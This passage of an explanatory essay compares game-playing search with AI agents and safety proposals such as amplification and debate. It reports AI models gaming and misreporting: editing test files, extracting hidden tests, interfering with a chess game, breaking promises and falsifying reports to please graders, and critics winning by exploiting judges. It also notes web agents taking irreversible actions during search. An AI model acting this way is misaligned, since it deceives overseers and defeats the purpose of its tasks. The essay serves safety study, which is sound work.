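A Go program can examine a terrible move without playing it, because its search runs on an exact internal copy of the game. Koh and colleagues' agent has no internal copy of the website, so it has to take an action to find out what the action does. If it tries the "place order" button during a search, it places an order. This did no harm in the experiments, because the researchers could reset their copies of the websites. Nobody can reset a real shop, and its prices and stock may change between attempts.

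The researchers suggest three ways around this. A second model could predict which actions are irreversible and block them, but it would sometimes be wrong. The agent could search in a learned model of the website, but that model would differ slightly from the real site, which is the same problem MuZero has. Or developers could limit search to work that is easy to undo, such as editing a program or a spreadsheet. The last option is the safest and keeps most of what makes search work in games, but it excludes many of the tasks people want agents to do.

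The rules of Go also give the program a complete list of moves. A web agent has only 12 types of action, such as clicking, scrolling and typing, but it can type any text. Its search considers only the actions that the language model generates.

Finally, a game has an end that the program can recognize. The web search ends when GPT-4o's score is high enough, so the same score is used to judge progress and to decide when the task is over. If AlphaZero overrates a position, further visits may still correct the estimate, but a large enough overestimate of a page ends the web search.

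### When the search moves inside the model

Later work kept parts of this design. *ExACT* (2024) used a form of Monte Carlo tree search for web agents and tried scoring pages through a debate between several copies of a model. *RLAnything* (2026) instead trained an agent and its reward model together, while also adapting the tasks, and found that this produced better computer-use agents than training the agent alone. The reward model helps shape the agent during training, so it doesn't have to guide a search during each task.

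There is little public evidence on whether the leading agents of 2026 run a tree search around their models. They do reason at length before acting, and a model can propose, compare and reject plans within that reasoning. R1-Zero learned to do this in mathematics without a search tree, and the prover h1 also worked without one. Web agents didn't need explicit search even in 2024. The best agent that Koh and colleagues list for WebArena solved 45.7% of the tasks without it, more than twice as many as their own search agent.

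If the model compares plans internally, the board-game argument no longer explains how the agent becomes coherent. Researchers could cut Leela's search to a single node and measure how much coherence the rest of the search had added. In a reasoning model, the same network suggests the plans, judges them and picks one, so there is no separate evaluator to test. The model also need not compare all its plans on one scale. Such an agent may still be coherent, but its coherence would have to come from training.

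Unlike more search in Go, more reasoning can also make a model more likely to satisfy the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found this behavior in models from all the leading companies, and it became more common with reinforcement learning for reasoning and with greater reasoning effort. In most of the test environments, at least one model rarely did it, so the behavior isn't inevitable. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had learned to exploit faulty tasks during training or whether this style of reasoning leads to exploits by itself.

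### The closed world of a game

KataGo's attackers played strangely, but they beat it with legal moves under the rules of Go. A player's moves can change the position on the board, but not the rules for scoring it.

On a computer, the record of success is part of the agent's environment. Suppose a coding agent succeeds if its program passes a set of tests, and it can edit the test files. It has a 60% chance of passing by solving the problem and a 95% chance of passing by changing the tests. An agent that maximizes the recorded result will change the tests, and better search will only make it more likely to find this option.

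The tests in this example count as external because their results don't depend on a learned evaluator. A Go program also can't change its external test. Formal proof lacks this protection when a prover can edit definitions, so careful checkers go back to the original statement.

In a 2025 chess study by the AI safety organization Palisade Research, some models told to win interfered with the game instead of playing better. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that the study put honesty in conflict with achieving the goal. The result therefore shows what some models will do under that pressure, but not how often they do it in ordinary work.

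Redwood Research, another safety organization, trained two models on coding tasks and rewarded them for passing tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Released models can behave similarly. When the evaluation organization METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

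This evidence doesn't show that the agents are incoherent. A model that interferes with a chess game may be very effectively pursuing one fixed objective, which is to have the game counted as a win. AlphaZero can achieve that objective only by playing well, because legal moves are its only actions.

### Models that side with the grader

Reinforcement learning could give a model one consistent aim without a search procedure built around it. Developers train language models on many kinds of tasks, and an automatic grader scores each attempt. A model that learns to work out what the grader rewards, and then does it, has one strategy for all these tasks.

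In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to observe directly because a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave alike when the grader rewards what users want.

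The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the models' beliefs:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which graders prefer one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared the styles they used.

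The styles were deliberately unimportant, such as single or double quotation marks. Simply teaching the model what the grader likes wouldn't have been enough, because the model might conclude that users like it too. If *R₁* is the rate of single quotation marks when the grader prefers them and users don't, and *R₂* is the rate when the preferences are swapped, the measure is

*Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂)*, where *logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R))*

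A positive number means the model agrees with the grader. The logarithm makes common styles comparable with rare ones, whose rates can't fall far.

The team first tried the method on models it had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, although the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The team then applied it to four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from a single o3 training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

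On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more often when these conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with invented European laws. The results changed much less when a conflict didn't involve the grader. Later checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authorities in the documents generally.

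The researchers then tested whether the model would keep a promise, which matters more than how it uses quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference from the grader.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
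|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the logarithmic scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The belief that graders reward completing the task left the late checkpoint's behavior almost unchanged, since it had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents. The large change came from the belief that graders reward honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

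Training that rewards cheating seems to make models follow the grader's preferences more. For one choice of coding style, the grader's preference changed the behavior of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for Redwood's test-editing version of the same model. The increase was much smaller for another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points.

### Limits and other readings

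The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. In two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase was small or uncertain. Later checkpoints might also be better at absorbing the documents or recalling them during longer reasoning. Højmark and colleagues checked these explanations for the increase and concluded that they don't account for the results, but they can't rule out every side effect of training a model on false documents.

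*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the finding by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that the method took a lot of adjustment and that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. The result is still a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

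The o3 checkpoints also differ from the models people use, which have had safety training. Released Claude models often recognize a test that tempts them to misbehave, and they resist. Bronson Schoen, one of the study's authors, attributes this to safety training and expects that an earlier Claude checkpoint would act like the o3 ones if it had learned to exploit its tasks and had no further safety training. If that is right, the result describes what this kind of training produces when nothing counteracts it. But safety training may have taught a reward-seeking model only that graders now reward good behavior, and behavioral tests would have trouble distinguishing that model from one that no longer seeks reward.

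How coherent the late checkpoint looks depends on how we describe its options. Its preference between keeping a promise and completing a task reverses when its beliefs about the grader change, but its preference between what the grader rewards and what the grader doesn't reward stays the same. As Shah's objection shows, one can always find some description that makes behavior look consistent. The description in terms of reward is more convincing because the researchers chose it beforehand and used it to predict the reversal.

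This reward-seeking still falls well short of a single ranking that governs everything the model does. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree that can vary by type of task. In tests designed to reveal it, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in only 39% to 42% of cases. A model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. The method can't distinguish these two motives, although they could lead to very different behavior once no grader is present.

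### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

A model can earn high rewards without representing reward. It could learn a separate trick for each training task, as Turner's argument about AlphaZero would allow. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay focused on reward-seeking, hypothesizes that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge, because a strategy that works across many tasks is reinforced by training on all of them.

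A simplified calculation shows the reasoning. Suppose each training update adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of any strategy that earned a higher reward than the alternatives:

*L_new = L_old + k*, where *L = ln(p / (1 − p))*

Here *p* is the share of attempts that use the strategy. Suppose *k* is 0.01, training lasts 1,000 updates, and every strategy starts at 1%. With only one task, a trick that works on it gains 10 in log-odds and reaches over 99% of attempts. If the updates are spread over 100 tasks, each trick gets only 10 of them and rises to about 1.1%. A strategy that helps on every task still gets all 1,000 updates and reaches above 99%.

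This assumes that what the model learns about the general strategy on one task carries over fully to the others. If only a tenth carries over, the strategy reaches 3% on each task. The hypothesis therefore depends on how well reward-seeking transfers between tasks compared with more specific skills, which is hard to measure in a real training run.

*Physics of RL* uses a more detailed model. In its simulations, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeking model at all. Readers also objected that reward-seeking may bring no advantage if the model has to learn each task's specific skills anyway. They added that varied training would also favor the many harmless abilities that are useful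 across tasks, such as arithmetic.

Other studies support equations of this kind for simpler traits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

*change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)*

where *z* measures a trait and *w* is how much more common an output becomes relative to the average. A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward itself, as long as it tends to occur in outputs that do. In a small artificial example where the researchers could calculate everything exactly, the equation tracked the traits very well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) fitted a related equation to one training run and used it to predict how much different rewards would rise in 318 runs. Predictions and results had a correlation of 0.79. Neither result shows that reward-seeking itself spreads in this way.

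Doing what the user intended is also a general strategy, and it competes with reward-seeking. Suppose graders reward the intended behavior in 98% of training tasks and something else in the remaining 2%. A reward-seeking model can earn reward at most 2 percentage points more often than an equally skilled model that follows the user's intentions. Training can build on this small advantage over many updates. With perfect graders the advantage disappears, and the outcome depends more on which tendency was stronger before reinforcement learning began. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines such starting conditions and describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics. In Go, the rules serve as the grader, so a program seeking reward would have no reason to play differently from one seeking to win.

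## Proposals that keep the search but replace the win condition with a judge

Open-ended tasks have no rules that could serve as the grader, so one response is to build a better judge. Two such proposals, amplification and debate, have training loops that resemble AlphaZero's. In amplification, people break hard questions into easier ones, and in debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge.

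### Amplification

In October 2017, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed to AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for amplification, a strategy Christiano had already proposed for making AI safer, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. AlphaGo Zero's policy suggests moves, search improves on the suggestions, and training teaches the policy to choose the improved moves directly. Amplification has a similar loop, with careful thinking in place of the tree search. In one version, it works like this:

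1. A person receives a hard question and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that answer directly.
5. They repeat the process with the improved model, which can now help with harder questions.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification as a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly.

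Splitting questions and combining the answers replaces search. The game's result has no close equivalent, which Christiano saw as an advantage. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures what people care about, and nobody knows where to get one, whereas AlphaGo Zero's loop seems to need only a way of improving a policy. Christiano accepted that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world wouldn't keep a system aligned with what people want, but letting the system think longer might, if it started out close to aligned.

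But AlphaGo Zero's loop also uses the result of the game. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that someone eventually wins, which keeps the policy tied to real outcomes. Even a game of random moves has a winner. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense than amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

If games never ended, a network that rated every position at 0 would be perfectly consistent, and more search would never change its ratings. Finished games rule this out because their results give them known values, and these determine the value of every other position.

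Amplification has a weaker starting point, the questions that a person can answer without help. Mistakes in those answers carry into the answers built on them. If an answer depends on four simpler ones, each correct 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four are correct 81% of the time. If each of those four depends on four others that are also correct 95% of the time, all sixteen are correct 44% of the time. The person can catch some mistakes by asking the same question in different ways, but not mistakes that every copy of the model makes.

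### What Yudkowsky thinks is missing

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the comparison between amplification and AlphaGo in 2018. He argued that AlphaGo keeps playing to win as it grows stronger because an exact formula defines winning, and that amplification has no such formula.

Yudkowsky's example is a network that finds somewhat better Go moves when it runs for longer. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, run the second for another 200, and repeat. This wouldn't keep producing stronger players if the original network stops improving at some point. Without an outside measure of success, the system can't detect whether its latest moves are better or worse.

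Christiano replied that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but that people would eventually reach good enough answers. The proposal depends mostly on this assumption. Yudkowsky was fairly optimistic about a civilization of long-lived Christianos, but the actual plan relied on imitations of people who each work for only a day. Each might understand a small step of a calculation while nobody understood its purpose, and then their good intentions wouldn't influence the result.

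Yudkowsky expects that a system much smarter than its human helpers will learn to manipulate them if it searches for whatever earns their approval. Christiano agreed and said that amplification has to improve the system without that kind of optimization.

AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, points to another weakness in the comparison. People measure a Go program's success on a single scale, so they don't separate its ability from its goals. A Go program that started pursuing something other than winning would look weaker, but an AI adviser with the wrong goals might look more and more capable.

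### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes keeping the two-player contest of board games and training AI systems through self-play, as with AlphaZero. Two systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge then picks the winner, and each system tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go are the judge. A novice can't tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good. But another copy of AlphaZero can show the best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on to the end of the game, when the novice only has to count the score. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also treats any two-player game with a winner and a loser as a debate about who wins, but adds that few problems take this form.

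For other questions, the proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument, just as a game follows one path through the tree of possible moves.

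A mathematical example shows how much a weak judge can achieve. Alice says how many primes there are below about a million. If the total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, so Bob points to that half. They keep halving the range, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. In general, Alice can win a two-turn debate about a question *q* if

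*there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1*

Here *x* is Alice's statement, *y* is Bob's reply, and *H* is 1 if the judge sides with Alice. With more turns and perfect play, a judge that runs a fast algorithm can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the judge has to be right about the last, simplest claim.

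Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment with a learned judge that could be wrong. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed, one at a time. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 passes per move, and the judge scored the revealed pixels at the end of each line of play the search tried.

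| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar may change its claim | Honest debater wins, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Search in the debate game made a mediocre judge much more accurate, but it also found a systematic weakness. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread over many digits. In the debate, most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a gap in it.

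| | AlphaGo Zero | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Tree search over moves | Splitting questions and combining the answers | Self-play over arguments and replies |
| What decides success | The rules | A person's judgment at each step | The judge's verdict |
| Main assumption | The simulator is exact | Thinking longer leads people to good answers and keeps the system aligned | Lying to this judge is harder than refuting the lie |

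### Debates with fallible judges

Recent experiments give debate moderate support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above guessing. Advice from a single AI that argued for one answer didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall may be due to chance.

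How debaters argue also affects people's verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that tactics such as jargon and wordiness shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge assess answers to programming and logic problems. The critic helped in three of five model pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Almost all of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

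*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained debaters to win, which the experiments above did not. It trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. In the debate version, the model alternated between solving problems and criticizing solutions. For example, if six of the judge's eight verdicts favored the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

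Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising, as happens with other learned verifiers when they are over-optimized. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with an answer key. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because developers can't tell when to stop training without an answer key.

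But debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early runs without limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

A critic can therefore win by exposing a mistake in the solution or by exploiting a mistake in the judge. KataGo's attackers could win only by exposing mistakes in KataGo's play, because the rules that decided the game had no mistakes to exploit.

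### Turner's diamonds

In 2022 Alex Turner objected to designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. His example is an AI meant to make as many diamonds as possible. Developers build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and train the actor to find the plans with the highest predictions.

Turner argues that even if this training works perfectly, the actor pursues high predictions rather than diamonds. For example, suppose plan A would produce a million diamonds, and the grader predicts a million. Plan B would produce none, but its description exploits a flaw in the grader that makes it predict a billion. The actor chooses B even if it knows that B produces no diamonds. An agent that valued diamonds would choose A and treat the flaw as a reason to distrust the grader.

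The actor can mislead the grader without physically tampering with it. Even if the grade were the rating that Albert Einstein would give the plan after long thought, the actor would still look for plans that would mislead him. Turner is about 95% confident that developers won't manage to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor.

Turner thinks some imperfect values are more dangerous than others. Two people might be obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. If both became superintelligent, they would both still make diamonds, whereas an AI that cared only about a grader's predictions would not.

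The argument applies only to an agent whose main goal is a high rating. A person who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the most appealing one uses a grader but doesn't have that goal. Developers can also use a grader to reward an agent during training without making the grader's approval the agent's goal. Turner accepts that training with amplification or debate could produce agents that value the task directly, so the argument doesn't refute either proposal. It counts against versions in which the finished agent pursues the overseer's ratings. The later o3 checkpoints, which increasingly followed the grader's preferences, suggest that training can push a model toward pursuing ratings even if nobody intends it.

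### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the debate-training study, agrees that an agent searching for highly rated plans may trick its grader. But Shah argues that agents with directly instilled values face the same problem in another form, because any capable agent's plans have to be strongly selected for something. If training gets that slightly wrong, strong selection leads to bad outcomes in either design.

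Developers might try to make an agent value diamonds by rewarding it whenever it makes one. If they sometimes mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, the agent may learn to value pictures. Or it may learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, make diamonds throughout its training, and later fill the universe with clear quartz. Both failures can happen without anyone tricking a grader.

Shah therefore asks for a way the grader design can fail that has no counterpart in the other design. Turner and Charles Foster, who took part in the discussion, answer that even when training succeeds, an agent that has learned to value ratings still wants to exploit the grader, whereas one that has learned to value diamonds makes diamonds. Shah objects that this compares perfect values with an imperfect grader. A perfect grader couldn't be exploited, and even an imperfect one would be enough if the agent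 couldn't find its errors.

Shah also sees an advantage in graders. Developers who aren't sure whether they want diamonds or sapphires can use a grader that favors plans that help them decide, whereas they would need to know the right answer when training an agent with fixed values.

Turner is right that the two goals differ, because the diamond agent would reject plan B and the rating agent wouldn't. But as Shah rightly says, this doesn't show which design is safer in practice, which depends on whether developers can instill a goal more accurately than they can protect a grader. Neither Turner nor Shah has measured this.

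### Can an agent avoid fooling itself?

An agent that values diamonds still needs a way to estimate how many a plan will produce. If it compares a huge number of plans and picks the one with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one that it overrates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

Foster suggests that a reflective agent would avoid this by considering how it chooses plans as well as the plans themselves. If it foresees that rating every possible plan would turn up one that its own evaluator overrates, it has a reason to choose in some other way. Similarly, a shopper who knows that limited-time offers cloud their judgment can leave the shop before deciding.

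Turner adds that people usually consider only a few plans, and that a sensible agent would avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it. Shah replies that considering only three plans isn't safe in itself, because something had to select those three from all possible plans. Wei Dai, another participant, points out that people search very little and still join cults and fall for scams, sometimes because of ideas they came up with themselves. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across such ideas just as often. Turner accepts that dangerous ideas may be more common than he had assumed, but maintains that an agent with the right goal at least isn't looking for them.

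Reflection alone also can't correct a goal. Shah imagines a diamond-making AI that finds a cheaper process that leaves more impurities. It has to decide whether the results are still diamonds. Foster expects a careful agent to look for less ambiguous savings first, or to commit to a purity limit before making the change. But if the agent has learned to value transparent rocks, it will accept quartz. And if its goal is a high rating, a better understanding of the grader's mistakes only helps it exploit them.

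### What each argument needs

None of the main arguments needs an exhaustive search, though Turner's early examples often use one:

| Claim | Width of search | Must the grader stay fixed? | Must the agent model mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search selects plans that the grader overrates | Wide enough to reach such a plan | Yes, while the search runs | No |
| An agent that wants high ratings looks for the grader's flaws | Can be narrow | No, but flaws must last long enough to exploit | Yes, the grader's |
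| An agent with slightly wrong values causes bad outcomes | Can be narrow | No grader needed | No |
| A reflective agent avoids fooling itself | Narrow or carefully directed | No | Yes, its own |

The first claim has the best evidence. In the best-of-N calculation, only a few hundred candidates were enough for rare errors to dominate the results, although neither the search nor the verifier had any information that the errors existed. Turner's stronger claim, that an exploitable grader almost always ruins the result, holds only as the search comes close to covering every possible plan.

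The researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change. Correcting a grader helps, as retraining helped KataGo, but someone has to find the grader's mistakes before the actor uses them to do damage. In KataGo's case, lost games revealed the mistakes.

Reflective avoidance demands the most of the agent, which has to suspect that its evaluator may be wrong about a kind of plan before it finds a convincing example. KataGo's own estimates gave almost no warning of the cyclic attack. A reflective agent might do better by noticing that a position or plan is unusual, but it can't avoid a mistake it has no reason to suspect.

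### A consistent agent or a divided design?

Foster at first argued that an agent that optimizes a grader's ratings works against itself. Shah replied that this is true only if part of the agent regards the grader as mistaken. Otherwise, the agent is just pursuing high ratings. Shah gave the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes an external reward signal and would gain nothing, by its own standards, from ignoring that signal. Foster accepted the point.

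So if the grader gives each plan a fixed score, the actor and grader together are coherent in the weaker sense. If plan B scores higher than plan A, they prefer it every time, and search imposes this consistency even if the grader's judgments are confused. They aren't coherent in the stronger sense, because they don't pursue diamonds, the objective their developers fixed in advance.

If the developers count as part of the system, they and the actor work against each other, because the developers try to make the grader harder to fool while the actor tries to fool it. Turner quotes a comparison with a toaster that has one element to heat the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it. Shah answers that directly instilled values create the same conflict, because developers try to make the agent's values match their own while the agent looks for plans that score well by whatever values it has.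 Byrnes agrees that describing an agent with slightly wrong values without including its developers hides the conflict but doesn't remove it.

Opposition between the parts of a system can be useful. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, and each side benefits from finding the other's mistakes. Debate is meant to use opposition in the same way, and in the study by Kenton and colleagues it kept the solver's answers accurate for longer. The critics that won by writing at length also pursued their reward consistently, but developers could no longer tell from their wins whether the solutions were correct.
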